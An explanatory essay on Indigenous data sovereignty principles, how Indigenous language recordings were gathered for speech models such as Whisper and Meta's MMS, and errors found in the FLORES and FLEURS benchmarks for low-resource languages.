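# Indigenous Data Sovereignty and Low-Resource Languages in the Evaluation and Deployment of Generative AI

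## What do Indigenous data sovereignty and AI evaluation mean?

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern the collection, storage, use and interpretation of data that come from them or concern them. AI evaluation is the testing of an AI system to find out how well it performs a task. Both apply to generative AI, which produces text, speech or images on request. Some developers now say their models cover more than a thousand languages. To check that claim for a language, somebody has to write questions in it, decide what a good answer looks like and score the model's answers, and the language's speakers often have no say in this process.

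### Indigenous data and the right to govern it

The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, in its draft study *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), defines Indigenous data as data, information or knowledge, in any format, that is about Indigenous peoples, comes from them or may affect them. Its examples include language, culture, genetic data, environments and resources. The definition applies regardless of who holds the data, so a university's tapes of elders, a ministry's census tables and a company's collection of web pages in an Indigenous language can all be Indigenous data.

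*The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) sorts Indigenous data into three categories: data about lands and the living things on them, data about individuals, and data about peoples as collectives, including their oral histories, clan knowledge and stories. One recording can fall into several categories. For example, an elder who records a clan story can agree to the use of their own voice, but the right to share the story may not be theirs alone.

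The claim is therefore collective. Kukutai (2023), in *Indigenous data sovereignty*, contrasts Indigenous data sovereignty with data-justice campaigns that concentrate on individuals, and cites Māori principles under which collective rights will, in some contexts, prevail over individual ones. This is probably the hardest part of the idea to reconcile with privacy law, which mostly starts from the individual. A speaker may want to donate recordings to a company while the group objects, and the principle alone does not determine when the group's wishes should prevail.

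State data sovereignty is the idea behind national "sovereign AI" programmes. *The CARE Principles* (2025), a set of slides, defines it as the principle that digital information is subject to the laws of the country where it is stored. Indigenous data sovereignty belongs to the people the data are about, wherever the data are stored, so they can assert it against the state as well as against a foreign company.

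The Expert Mechanism also distinguishes sovereignty from governance. Only Indigenous peoples can exercise sovereignty over their data. Governance means the rules and procedures for deciding what data people collect, how and why. Governments, universities and companies can adopt those rules. So a technology firm can follow Indigenous data governance, but it cannot grant Indigenous data sovereignty or claim to have achieved it. The mechanism applies both ideas to AI, including generative systems and the models that developers build from the data. Some Indigenous organisations have already turned these ideas into working guidance. The GovLab's *Selected Readings on Indigenous Data Governance* (2026) lists a Māori Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework, which the Māori data organisation Te Kāhui Raraunga published in 2025 for New Zealand's public service.

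### OCAP, the UN Declaration and CARE

The first widely used statement of Indigenous data sovereignty came from health research. In 1998 the steering committee of a First Nations and Inuit health survey in Canada was looking for a way to describe how communities should relate to the survey's data. Cathryn George, who represented the Association of Iroquois and Allied Indians, suggested ownership, control and access. The committee soon added possession, forming the acronym OCAP.

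The First Nations Information Governance Centre, in *Understanding OCAP®*, explains what each letter means:

- Ownership: a community owns its information collectively, in the same way that a person owns their personal information.
- Control: First Nations and their representative bodies are within their rights to seek control over every stage of research and information management that affects them.
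- Access: First Nations must be able to get at data about themselves wherever those data are, and to decide who else may.
- Possession: physical control of the data is the means by which a community can assert and protect its ownership.

Possession is the most practical of the four principles. If the only copy of a community's recordings sits on a university's server, the community's ownership depends on the university's cooperation. OCAP belongs to First Nations in Canada and was never meant for all Indigenous peoples. There are more than 600 First Nations communities, and each interprets the principles according to its own values and protocols. Some researchers complained that OCAP hindered research. Its defenders reply that a data-sharing agreement protects both parties, and that earlier "collaboration" often meant showing a community a finished research design and asking for its approval.

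International law followed when the United Nations General Assembly (2007) adopted the *Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* on 13 September of that year. Article 31 recognises the right of Indigenous peoples to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions, as well as their intellectual property in all of these. Its many examples include oral traditions and literatures. States must take effective measures, together with Indigenous peoples, to recognise and protect the exercise of these rights.

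The words "data" and "language" do not appear in Article 31. Languages come under Article 13, which covers the right to revitalise, use, develop and transmit them. The right to data is an inference from several articles read together, and the Expert Mechanism writes that the Declaration implies it. The inference is plausible, since a people could hardly control its oral traditions without controlling the recordings of them, but a company's lawyers could dispute it.

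They could also dispute its force, because a General Assembly declaration is not a treaty. In *Recognition of Indigenous Peoples*, Barume (2025), writing as the UN Special Rapporteur on the subject, answers that the Declaration restated rights from binding human rights conventions for the circumstances of Indigenous peoples and created no new ones. States would therefore owe Indigenous peoples these rights whether or not domestic law mentions them. Even if Barume is correct, the duties in Article 31 fall on states, and the article does not specify what an AI company in another country must do.

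CARE was an attempt to reach the people who hold the data. By the late 2010s many research funders wanted scientific data to be FAIR (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable). A FAIR dataset has a permanent identifier, a standard way to obtain it, a format that other software can read and a clear licence. In November 2018 Indigenous and allied researchers met in Gaborone, Botswana, and compared FAIR and other mainstream frameworks with Indigenous ones. As Carroll and colleagues recount, both kinds of framework dealt with the properties of data, but the Indigenous ones emphasised people and purpose. The participants thought the mainstream frameworks covered data properties well enough, so they wrote principles for people and purpose. CARE came out in September 2019 under the slogan "Be FAIR and CARE".

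Suppose linguists recorded ceremonial songs in the 1960s, and an archive has since given the recordings an identifier, an open file format and a permissive licence. The collection is now FAIR in every respect, but nothing in FAIR would prompt the archivist to ask whether the singers' descendants want a speech model trained on it. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* makes the broader criticism that open-data principles concentrate on features that make sharing easier and leave out history and differences in power.

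The four CARE principles are as follows:

- Collective benefit: data systems should work in such a way that Indigenous peoples gain from them, for example by using the data for their own policies and services.
- Authority to control: Indigenous peoples set the rules for their data, and take an active part in decisions about data that others hold.
- Responsibility: anyone who works with the data owes the people a respectful relationship, which includes investing in the community's own skills and grounding data in its languages.
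- Ethics: the rights and wellbeing of Indigenous peoples come first at every stage, and they are the ones who judge harms, benefits and future uses.

CARE has no counterpart to possession, the P in OCAP. Carroll and colleagues wrote the principles for communities and also for the non-Indigenous governments and institutions that, they note, hold most Indigenous data. Without a possession principle, CARE is easier to adopt than OCAP, and perhaps too easy, because a company could profess all four CARE principles and still keep all the Indigenous data it holds. Some institutions have made more specific changes. In December 2019, just before opening much of its digital collection to the public, the Smithsonian Institution issued a directive with a restriction code for sensitive material, such as items that a community regards as private to a particular clan.

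Indigenous data sovereignty still has little legal backing. Kukutai found few regulatory mechanisms that let Indigenous peoples directly control and benefit from their information. New Zealand had a detailed Māori Data Governance Model but no law to enforce it, and in 2025 the Expert Mechanism reported that government use of the model was still limited.

### Why "Indigenous" and "low-resource" are different things

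Writers on language technology often use the two words almost interchangeably. They belong to different kinds of description.

"Indigenous" is a political and historical status. The Declaration does not define Indigenous peoples. Barume explains the term as a human rights claim by distinct peoples who have suffered a particular pattern of wrongs, including the loss of ancestral lands and the destruction of cultural identity, and who are determined to keep their own institutions. Self-identification is a core criterion, together with that history. The rights that follow are collective and belong to the people, not the language. Barume insists that states must include peoples who have lost access to their languages, so a people can be Indigenous even if it has no fluent speakers.

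"Low-resource" is a loose technical description. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, searched the titles and abstracts of 80,314 papers in the main archive of language-technology research. They found 4,789 that applied the term, or a similar one, to a total of 1,073 languages, which ranged from a few hundred speakers to more than a billion. A language model extracted the data, so the exact counts may be off, but only a very large error would make the usage look consistent. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) closely read 150 papers and also found little agreement on what qualifies. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) argues that researchers apply the term to almost anything other than English, sometimes just to make a mediocre paper look more interesting.

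A low-resource language has little digital text or speech for building and testing AI, however many speakers it has. Most of the world's languages are low-resource. Massoud and Ahmadi scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the availability of text collections, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and translated texts. Almost 74% scored below 10, and more than half of those scored zero.

A language's low-resource status can also change. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) therefore prefers the term "low-resourced", which describes a state with outside causes, to "low-resource", which sounds like a permanent trait. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) traces many of these causes to colonial rule, which kept local languages out of schools, courts and offices. It also reports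 the objection that talking about "resources" already treats a language as raw material for someone else's industry.

Indigenous peoples' rights over data in their languages do not depend on how much of that data exists. Te reo Māori, the language of the Indigenous Māori people of New Zealand, has roughly 200,000 speakers. It has much less digital material than English but considerably more than most languages, and a Māori radio station has built its own speech recognition system. If someone released a billion words of te reo Māori, the language would no longer be low-resource, but Māori rights in those words would not change.

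Hausa has tens of millions of speakers, mainly in Nigeria and Niger, and researchers regularly call it low-resource. Its speakers as a whole are not an Indigenous people in the sense of the Declaration. Barume states that in Africa the term refers only to a limited number of communities, mostly hunter-gatherers and pastoralists, whose ways of life others have treated as backward. Hausa speakers may still have good reasons to want a say over AI in their language, but they would have to base their case on something other than Indigenous rights, such as privacy, copyright, consumer protection or ordinary democratic politics.

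South Sámi, which about five hundred people speak in Norway and Sweden, is both an Indigenous and a low-resource language. The Saami Council, which represents the Sámi people, adopted its own data principles, based on CARE, in 2024. Hausa also lacks data, but a collection drive could plausibly produce millions of Hausa sentences within a few years. Five hundred South Sámi speakers cannot write that much, and in a group that small, listeners may well recognise the voice on a recording.

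Confusing "Indigenous" with "low-resource" leads to mistakes in both directions. Treating an Indigenous language as merely "low-resource" suggests that the solution is to collect more data. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* tells researchers to stop complaining and do just that. This seems sensible for Finnish, the author's own language, but it skips the question of permission when a people claims authority over its language data. Stretching "Indigenous" to cover every underserved language also does harm. Barume warns of this with "local communities", which environmental agreements often merge with Indigenous peoples. The merger can give rights to dominant neighbours who took Indigenous land, or leave Indigenous peoples with the other group's weaker protections.

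### The steps of an evaluation

Hausa is a convenient first example because it raises the problems of scarcity without those of Indigenous status. In a hypothetical case, a state health ministry in northern Nigeria wants to offer a chatbot that answers pregnant women's spoken questions in Hausa, and hires a contractor to test one.

The contractor has to choose a task to test. Translating English leaflets into Hausa is easy to test because the leaflets already exist, but the clinics need a model that can answer a worried woman's question. A model can be good at one task and poor at the other, so whoever picks the task decides what the score measures. The contractor may look for an existing benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule for comparing systems, but most languages have none. Massoud and Ahmadi point out that without a benchmark, nobody can verify a developer's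 claim to cover a language.

The next step is to choose the items, which are the individual questions. Translating an English set is quick, but the questions will be the ones its English authors thought of. Collecting real questions from clinics takes longer and requires the women's permission. This choice determines whose concerns and whose way of speaking the test will contain.

Each item usually needs a reference answer, the text that the benchmark treats as correct. For a medical question in Hausa, someone must decide whose medical advice and which variety of Hausa that answer follows. Smart and colleagues describe how colonial powers drew the border between Nigeria and Niger through Hausa-speaking communities. Spelling now differs slightly between the two countries. For example, Nigerians write one sound as an apostrophe and a "y", while people in Niger write it as a single hooked letter.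 A program that compares answers letter by letter will mark one country's spelling as wrong.

Running the model also involves choices. The contractor selects a version, writes the instructions in Hausa or English, and decides whether the model gets one attempt or several. The developer usually controls access and may replace the model a month later. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer also receives a copy of every question.

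There are three common ways to score the results, one of which is to use a formula. For the part of the system that turns speech into text, the usual formula is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the reference. If the reference has 20 words and the system gets two wrong, leaves one out and adds one, the rate is 4/20, or 20%. Whoever chooses the formula decides which differences count as errors and how much weight each one gets.

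Formulas work badly for open questions, which have many good answers, so the contractor may pay people to rate the answers instead. Its important decisions are then whom to hire and what to tell them to look for. A midwife from Kano and a linguistics student in London could both be fluent and still disagree about whether an answer is useful.

The cheaper option is a model judge, a language model that scores another model's answers in place of a person. The contractor gives it the question, the answer, written criteria and sometimes the reference answer. The judge grades the answer or picks the better of two, and can process thousands in an hour. The contractor chooses the judge and writes the criteria, but does not control how well the judge handles Hausa. If it handles Hausa poorly, it may give high marks to fluent nonsense, and somebody who sees only the average score will not notice.

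Someone then decides what to publish, and the contract may leave this choice to the ministry, the contractor or the developer. The contractor could release the questions, the answers, a breakdown by topic, a single percentage or nothing. Publishing the questions lets outsiders check the work, but it also lets developers train their next model on the test.

The last decision is whether to deploy the system, which means putting it into use with real people. Suppose the raters judged 82% of the answers to be safe. The ministry cannot learn from the test whether 82% is enough, or what should happen to the women who receive the other 18%. Deployment depends on a judgement about what harm is acceptable, and the person who makes it may never have seen any of the test items.

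If the test had been in te reo Māori or South Sámi, each of these decisions would also have raised a question of Indigenous authority. The items and reference answers are Indigenous data under the Expert Mechanism's definition because they contain an Indigenous people's language. The score's status is less certain, since a developer could fairly object that it describes a product and not a people. But the definition includes data that may affect Indigenous peoples, and a published claim that a model "speaks" South Sámi could well affect them if a school or health service acts on it. A people could therefore own every recording of its language and still have no say over the reference answers, the choice of judge or the decision to deploy the system, even though the Indigenous-rights standard would be free, prior and informed consent.

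## How did Indigenous language data get into AI models?

Developers have obtained Indigenous language data in five main ways: crawling the web, copying religious recordings and translations, using broadcast and museum archives, asking volunteers to contribute, and paying speakers. Free, prior and informed consent would mean asking the Indigenous people as a whole before collecting anything. Developers can use any of these methods without doing that, and some methods don't involve asking the individual speaker either.

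### Web crawling and the Whisper dispute

A web crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and copies what it finds, such as news articles, Wikipedia entries and videos. Thousands of unconnected people made this material, and the copyright generally belongs to them, their employers or their publishers. The crawler's operator normally doesn't ask any of them for permission. Somebody who put a language lesson online in 2012 knew that strangers could watch it, but could hardly have expected a company to train a speech model on it.

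The best-known dispute over this route concerns Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in September 2022. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. According to Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*, 1,381 of those hours were in te reo Māori. The count is probably rough, because 680,000 hours is too much audio for people to check the language of each recording by ear.

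OpenAI's paper on Whisper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), describes collecting training data mainly from English-centric parts of the internet. Most languages had fewer than 1,000 hours. The amount of training data in a language strongly predicted Whisper's accuracy in it, so the paper recommends a targeted effort to gather more data in rarer languages. That makes sense for accuracy, but it also gives developers a reason to seek the recordings that some communities are guarding.

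Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that had built its own speech recognition system, objected publicly to Whisper. In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that a single model for many languages was a technical breakthrough. Their main questions were where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to build something from the data and release the result openly (quoted in Willison, 2023).

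Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told Context that generative AI could "absolutely assist" in reviving Indigenous languages. But he was concerned that a non-Māori organisation had released a Māori speech model. He said it is "up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori". Te Hiku had already turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. OpenAI did not respond to Context's request for comment.

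In *Māori language governance & removal*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user mmitchell later proposed that OpenAI retrain Whisper without te reo Māori and work with Māori on how others may use their data. A reply pointed out that the request was on the page of an English-only version and that the multilingual one was elsewhere. Even if OpenAI had agreed, it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

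This is why Te Hiku cares so much about where recordings are stored. In the conference slides *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, Mahelona (2022) advised communities to start a radio station but not to keep their data on "free" platforms such as YouTube or Facebook. The possession principle in OCAP follows the same reasoning.

### Bible recordings and Massively Multilingual Speech

*Faithful Transcription* notes that for many languages, the largest source of transcribed speech is a recording of the Bible. Missionary organisations have produced recordings in more than a thousand languages, which suit developers because the text is the same across languages and comes in numbered verses, so a program can match the audio to the words.

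Faith Comes By Hearing, a nonprofit in New Mexico, is one of the largest producers of scripture recordings. *MaSS* (2019) reports that only native speakers take part. A recording may have between one and twenty-five voices, and the organisation sometimes adds background music after discussing it with the community. So the readers knew they were recording scripture for others to hear, but nothing about reading the Gospels aloud would have suggested that the recordings might one day be used to train a machine to speak. The copyright belongs to the organisation and the bodies that license translations to it.

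Meta used these recordings in its Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS) project. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2023) describes models that transcribe and synthesise speech in 1,107 languages and identify 4,017. The team took 55,000 hours of New Testament readings in 1,362 languages from Faith Comes By Hearing and two other Bible sites. Where recordings came with text, software cut each chapter into verses of about 12 seconds. The team then trained a trial model on half of each recording, used it to transcribe the other half, and discarded passages with too many errors. That left 44,700 hours in 1,107 languages. For language identification, the team added 7,700 hours of Bible stories, evangelistic messages and songs in 3,809 languages from another missionary source, Global Recordings Network.

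Pratap and colleagues also used the Bible to test the model, because existing benchmarks covered only a small fraction of the languages. They set aside the Gospel of Mark for development and the Gospel of John for testing. Most recordings had a single reader, often a man, so for most languages the published error rate measures how well the model transcribes one person reading John after it has trained on the same person reading other books. Meta built a separate speech synthesis model for each language, generally from a single recording, so the artificial voice is likely to resemble the reader's.

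Pratap and colleagues report consulting Christian ethicists, who concluded that most Christians would not consider the New Testament too sacred for machine learning. They also asked native speakers of a few languages, including Mongolian and Persian, about possible religious bias in the output, but could not find speakers of most of the languages. They do not mention permission from the Bible organisations, the people who read the text aloud or the communities in their data and ethics sections. Meta's ethical inquiry was about the use of the New Testament, and Christian ethicists have no standing to decide how the readers' voices or the communities' languages are used.

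*Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (June 2026) objects that Meta built speech synthesis for four Indigenous languages in Canada from scraped recordings, in apparent violation of Faith Comes By Hearing's terms. It says Meta then released the models without the knowledge or permission of the people whose voices it had used. Two language organisations wrote the paper with Aidan Pine of Canada's National Research Council: the First Peoples' Cultural Council, a public corporation that supports First Nations languages in British Columbia, and the Endangered Languages Project, a US nonprofit.

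The charge about the terms is plausible but unproven. Faith Comes By Hearing's *API License Agreement* (2021), which predates MMS, lets developers build free Bible apps that follow the organisation's statement of faith. Users of those apps may listen for personal, non-commercial purposes on a single device, and any other use needs further consent. Training a speech model is clearly outside those limits. However, the agreement binds people who obtain recordings through the organisation's developer interface, and Pratap and colleagues write only that they downloaded the files, so it may not have applied to them. They may also have had separate permission, though they mention none.

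The two organisations also go too far when they write that Meta's researchers reported consulting no Indigenous communities or speakers before the release. The researchers don't describe any consultation with Indigenous communities, but they don't state in the paper's data or ethics sections that none took place.

Even a proven breach of the terms would not do much for the speakers, because the terms are a contract between Faith Comes By Hearing and whoever uses its recordings. The organisation could sue Meta, forgive it or sell it a licence without having to ask the people it recorded or their communities.

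### Archives and the Sámi corpus

Linguists, museums and broadcasters have recorded Indigenous speakers for more than a century. In many countries the copyright in a recording belongs to whoever arranged it, so an archive can often license a tape without asking the speaker's family. People recorded in the 1960s agreed, at best, to let researchers or radio listeners hear them. Others refused to be recorded, and Taiuru, a Māori ethicist, writes that learned elders shied away from it.

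Sámi researchers have built a text archive with the agreement of its contributors. *The Ethical Question* (Wiechetek, Pirinen and colleagues, 2024) describes this archive, SIKOR, which the University of Tromsø and the Norwegian Sámi Parliament have been assembling since at least 2006. The team negotiated with publishers, newspapers, broadcasters and individual writers. The Sámi newspaper Ávvir donated all its volumes from 1996 onwards. Most writers were willing to share their work if the team used it only to develop language tools and did not publish it in full. The collection therefore has a public part, mostly bureaucratic texts, and a closed part for copyrighted work. Sámi political leaders authorised the developers, who promised in return to make the tools publicly available.

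Wiechetek and colleagues use this experience to argue against training large language models on small Indigenous corpora, at least in the usual way, partly because there is too little text. The South Sámi corpus has about two million words, while the smallest corpus they knew of that had produced a usable language model, an Icelandic one, had 2.7 billion. They estimate that every South Sámi speaker would have to write non-stop for ten years to produce enough text.

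The quality of the text is a separate problem, which more text of the same kind would make worse. Most writers in the South Sámi corpus learned the language at school, with a few hours of teaching a week. Spelling errors affected about 9% of words in a South Sámi sample, compared with 0.65% in an Icelandic one. Much of the text is translated and follows Norwegian or Swedish too closely. The idiomatic South Sámi phrasing is something like "mine are red trousers", but many texts use a literal "I own red trousers". A model trained on these texts will learn the second form as normal. People will publish its output, the next model will train on that, and the body that sets the South Sámi standard will have less and less influence.

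Wiechetek and colleagues also tested a translation system on a news report about Sámi protests in Oslo against wind farms. The South Sámi translation described the Norwegian government as a helper, whereas the original described it as violating human rights. A bilingual reader might catch the mistake, but a developer who doesn't know South Sámi would not.

The argument about quantity may not last. Models trained on many languages at once can use patterns learned from related ones, and they need less text in each new language than a model built from scratch. But if two million words become enough, those words will be more valuable to developers, and permission will matter more. The team considers it unethical to take scarce texts for free, without credit, and sell the community tools that its members cannot modify. The team does not oppose the technology itself, and reports that translation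 and text generation are high on the wish lists of the Indigenous communities it has worked with.

### Volunteers and paid speakers

Volunteers know more about how developers will use their voices. Those who contribute to Common Voice, a speech collection that the Mozilla Foundation maintains, make recordings specifically for speech technology and know that others will reuse them. But they don't know which companies will do so or what those companies will build, and each volunteer can give permission only for their own voice.

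*Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that Common Voice covered about 130 languages before a fund that Meta supported helped more than 170 other language communities join. Meta has also used the collection in its own speech models. This isn't necessarily bad for the volunteers, who get a public dataset that anyone, including them, can build on. But Meta, which helped pay for the collection, was also well placed to profit from it.

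Omnilingual ASR, which Meta released in November 2025, is a speech recognition system for more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no such system had covered before. Unlike the MMS team, its developers commissioned new recordings through vendors, and local organisations found and paid native speakers. The developers aimed to record ten speakers per language, for an hour each, in 350 to 400 languages. Speakers chose from more than 1,500 prompts, such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many acquaintances, and could skip any they disliked. They were instructed to leave out personal details. Meta then openly released the recordings and transcripts in more than 300 languages.

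Two years after MMS, Meta's vendors found and paid speakers of more than 300 languages, so it is hard to defend MMS by arguing that asking speakers is impractical on this scale. Meta had the budget to do this in 2023, though a small research team may not have.

The paid recordings, which would total at most 4,000 hours at the full target, are also a small part of the data used to train Omnilingual ASR. Before learning to transcribe, the system trained on 3.84 million hours of untranscribed speech in 1,239 languages, plus another 460,000 hours in languages the team had not identified. Keren and colleagues describe a large part of this speech only as an internal collection. They also used internal data from Meta's earlier speech systems and gave lower priority to new recordings in languages those systems already covered, so the Bible readings probably still matter for many of the 1,107 languages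 in MMS.

Paying speakers of an Indigenous language for their data does not establish that they were entitled to agree on their people's behalf. A vendor can find ten fluent people who want the work, but their community may not have authorized them to share its language. The First Peoples' Cultural Council and its co-authors suggest that communities ask companies how they check whether a speaker has the authority to share what "belongs to their community". No such authority exists for Hausa, and fair pay and a clear explanation may be the most a developer can offer its speakers.

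### What copyright and privacy law leave out

One speaker in the Omnilingual recordings started from a playful prompt about life as a bird and ended with a detailed account of how local birds nest. Suppose this speaker belonged to an Indigenous people and the account drew on knowledge that its families pass down and do not share with outsiders.

Copyright law would be of little use to the people whose knowledge is in this recording. It protects authors' works and, separately, recordings. The rights in this recording would go to the speaker, the vendor or Meta, depending on the contract. Copyright does not usually cover knowledge, and what the people know about birds has no identifiable author. An old story may have had an author, but copyright expires, and nobody owns a language's words or grammar. Context describes the use of scraped data as a legal grey area, and artists have sued the makers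 of image generators over it. If copyright holders win, a publisher or broadcaster could demand payment, but the people whose knowledge was recorded would still have no claim of their own.

Privacy law would not help the families much either. The speaker's voice may count as personal data, and in many countries a company would need a legal ground, such as consent, to use it. But the speaker can give that consent alone. The protection also usually weakens or ends if the developer removes everything that identifies the speaker, or if the speaker dies. Meta's instruction to leave out personal details made sense for privacy but did not protect the knowledge about birds, which is Indigenous data even though it identifies nobody.

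Federally recognised tribes in the United States can restrict data collection on their reservations. The AI ethicist Michael Running Wolf told Context that this power ends at the reservation's border, and that outsiders can collect data without the tribe noticing. He added that companies have no legal duty to pay communities for their data or give them access to it. The UN Declaration does not bind companies, since its duties fall on states. Some communities have therefore written licences that use copyright to impose collective conditions, but these can only work for material whose copyright the communities hold.

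### The case for open collection and the communities' answer

The best argument for collecting widely is that a language missing from the data gets no tools. Keren and colleagues point out that many small languages are mainly oral, so without speech recognition, people cannot search their recorded archives of folktales and speeches. Their speakers also go without dictation, subtitles and voice-based tools for people with disabilities. Younger speakers may then increasingly use a dominant language that has these tools. On this view, choosing to leave a language out also harms people, and researchers who avoid small languages for fear of an ethical mistake may do more harm than those who work on them.

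Keren and colleagues add that openness can give communities more control. Speakers of an unsupported language can add it to Omnilingual ASR with a few transcribed recordings, and the smallest versions run on low-power devices. If Meta had kept the system closed, these speakers would have had to wait for the company to add their language.

Te Hiku, the Sámi team and the First Peoples' Cultural Council all accept that such tools can be useful, but they object to the idea that a language's need for data entitles anyone to take it. The First Peoples' Cultural Council and its co-authors ask that community collaborators own the data and models entirely, and that companies get clear consent from a community language authority before releasing either openly. Consent would have to continue throughout the project, including before deployment. They warn that an open licence spreads the effects of a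 bad collection, because anyone can build on it. Someone could use a synthesis model to imitate a community member who has died, for example. MMS came with a non-commercial licence, as Willison noted in *Introducing speech-to-text, text-to-speech, and more for 1,100+ languages*, but a non-commercial imitation of a dead relative could be just as distressing.

They also doubt that the promised tools will be good enough. They write that companies may demonstrate a product in English without explaining that it will be much worse in an Indigenous language, and that such demonstrations can draw money away from the steady local work that keeps people speaking the language.

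Māori disagree among themselves too. Taiuru argues that Māori are perhaps the worst offenders in commercialising their own language, for example by charging for an online dictionary or keeping newly coined terms to themselves. In Taiuru's view, nobody speaks out until a Māori-owned business is under threat. "The community" may therefore include companies with interests of their own, though this doesn't give OpenAI a right to the recordings.

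Open collection is easiest to defend for large low-resource languages that do not belong to an Indigenous people. African Next Voices, for example, is gathering tens of thousands of hours of speech in up to twenty of Africa's most widely spoken languages. Two universities and Data Science Nigeria lead the project, with money from the Gates Foundation and Meta. Millions could benefit from it, and no single people has the right to refuse on behalf of all the speakers.

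The argument that Indigenous languages can't get tools without data is a good reason to ask a community for its data, but it doesn't justify taking the data without asking. Te Hiku built its speech recognition from data that it still controls, but Mahelona also lists $15 million in funding among its achievements. A people with five hundred speakers and no radio station may have to choose between accepting a company's model on the company's terms and waiting years for any model. Community-controlled development does not yet offer them much.

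## Why do standard tests misjudge low-resource languages?

Most standard tests for low-resource languages began as English text that translators turned into reference answers. A model loses points when its output differs from those answers, even if the translator made the mistake. Other flaws raise scores, so someone who doesn't speak the language can't tell whether a score is too high or too low.

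### The making of FLORES and FLEURS

FLORES, a translation test, and FLEURS, a speech test, are among the most widely used benchmarks for these languages. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) describes 3,001 sentences from English Wikipedia that professionals translated into 101 languages. In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) identify the sources more precisely as three Wikipedia sister projects: Wikinews, the travel guide Wikivoyage and the children's books of Wikijunior. Because every language has the same sentences, a developer can test translation directly between any two of them, such as Spanish and Aymara, an advantage that would be lost if speakers wrote a separate test for each language.

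*Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the test's creators checked its translations. Reviewers read a 20% sample in each language and scored it out of 100, and a translation needed 90 to pass. A later edition covered more than 200 languages. The Open Language Data Initiative, a community project, now maintains the test as FLORES+.

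Conneau, Ma and colleagues (2022) built *FLEURS* from the translations of 2,009 FLORES sentences, aiming to have three native speakers read each one aloud in each of 102 languages. Other workers discarded recordings that didn't match the text. In the first version, about 21.5% of the sentences were missing because none of their recordings had passed. The written translations serve as the reference answers, so any mistake in these translations is also in FLEURS.

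### Errors in the reference answers

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that objected to Whisper, reviewed the Māori part of both tests in 2024. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues assessed it as they would a student's work and found grammar mistakes typical of beginners and intermediate learners, often because the translator had kept the English sentence structure. Many macrons, the bars that mark long vowels, were wrong. The translator had also used *taumaha* for heavy traffic, though the word describes something physically or emotionally heavy.

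The recordings had problems too. They seemed to have only four speakers, two of whom pronounced Māori poorly, and some speakers misread their sentences. The content mentioned Māori people only four times, each time about their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago.

Te Hiku builds its own Māori speech recognition, so it has an interest in discrediting a test that its competitors use. But the data are public, and any fluent speaker can check the examples. A bigger limitation is that Duncan and colleagues give examples of the mistakes without counting them, so the share of bad sentences is unknown. They also object that anyone can copy and spread the faulty sentences, which matters more for a language that its people are trying to revive than for English.

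The problems also affect African languages. *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* (2022) reports that a linguist had found misspellings and incorrect tone marks in the Yorùbá translations. Abdulmumin and colleagues then had native-speaker volunteers review four more African languages in the two public parts of FLORES. The volunteers corrected 632 of the 997 Hausa sentences in one part (63%), but only 70 of the 1,012 in the other (7%). Abdulmumin and colleagues don't explain the difference, and the volunteers may have checked one part more closely. The volunteers also corrected about a fifth of the isiZulu sentences and between 6% and 8% of those in Northern Sotho and Xitsonga.

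Some of the Hausa errors were serious. For example, the name of the American organisation Planned Parenthood was translated word for word, as something like "planned parents". Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that much of the Hausa was machine-translated, because several wrong word choices matched those of Google Translate. If so, scoring against these references would favour Google's system over one that translated the words correctly.

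Taguchi and colleagues rechecked the first 50 sentences of FLORES+ in four languages. Their reviewers judged 34 correct in Japanese, 27 in Asante Twi, 12 in South Azerbaijani and one in Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar. Each language had only one reviewer, and a stricter or more lenient person would have reached different totals. Even so, it is hard to see how the Jinghpaw translations met a 90% standard.

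### Word error rate and a misread sentence

A bad recording can also make a good speech recogniser look bad. The formula for word error rate is:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I count the substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N the words in the reference. Duncan and colleagues give an example in which the speaker misread part of a FLEURS sentence. That part has 15 words in the reference, and the speaker changed five of them:

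| Reference | What the speaker said |
|---|---|
| I | E |
| ka | kia |
| hiahia | haehae |
| te | kē |
| kia | ki |

Suppose a recogniser transcribes exactly what the speaker said. Compared with the 15-word reference, its transcript has five substitutions and no deletions or insertions, so its word error rate is (5 + 0 + 0) / 15, or 33%. A recogniser that output the intended sentence without using the recording would score 0%. This favours any model that was trained on the sentences, which is possible because they are public.

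We can't judge from one fragment how common such misreadings are. But the workers who compared recordings with sentences should have discarded this one, so their check was not reliable for Māori.

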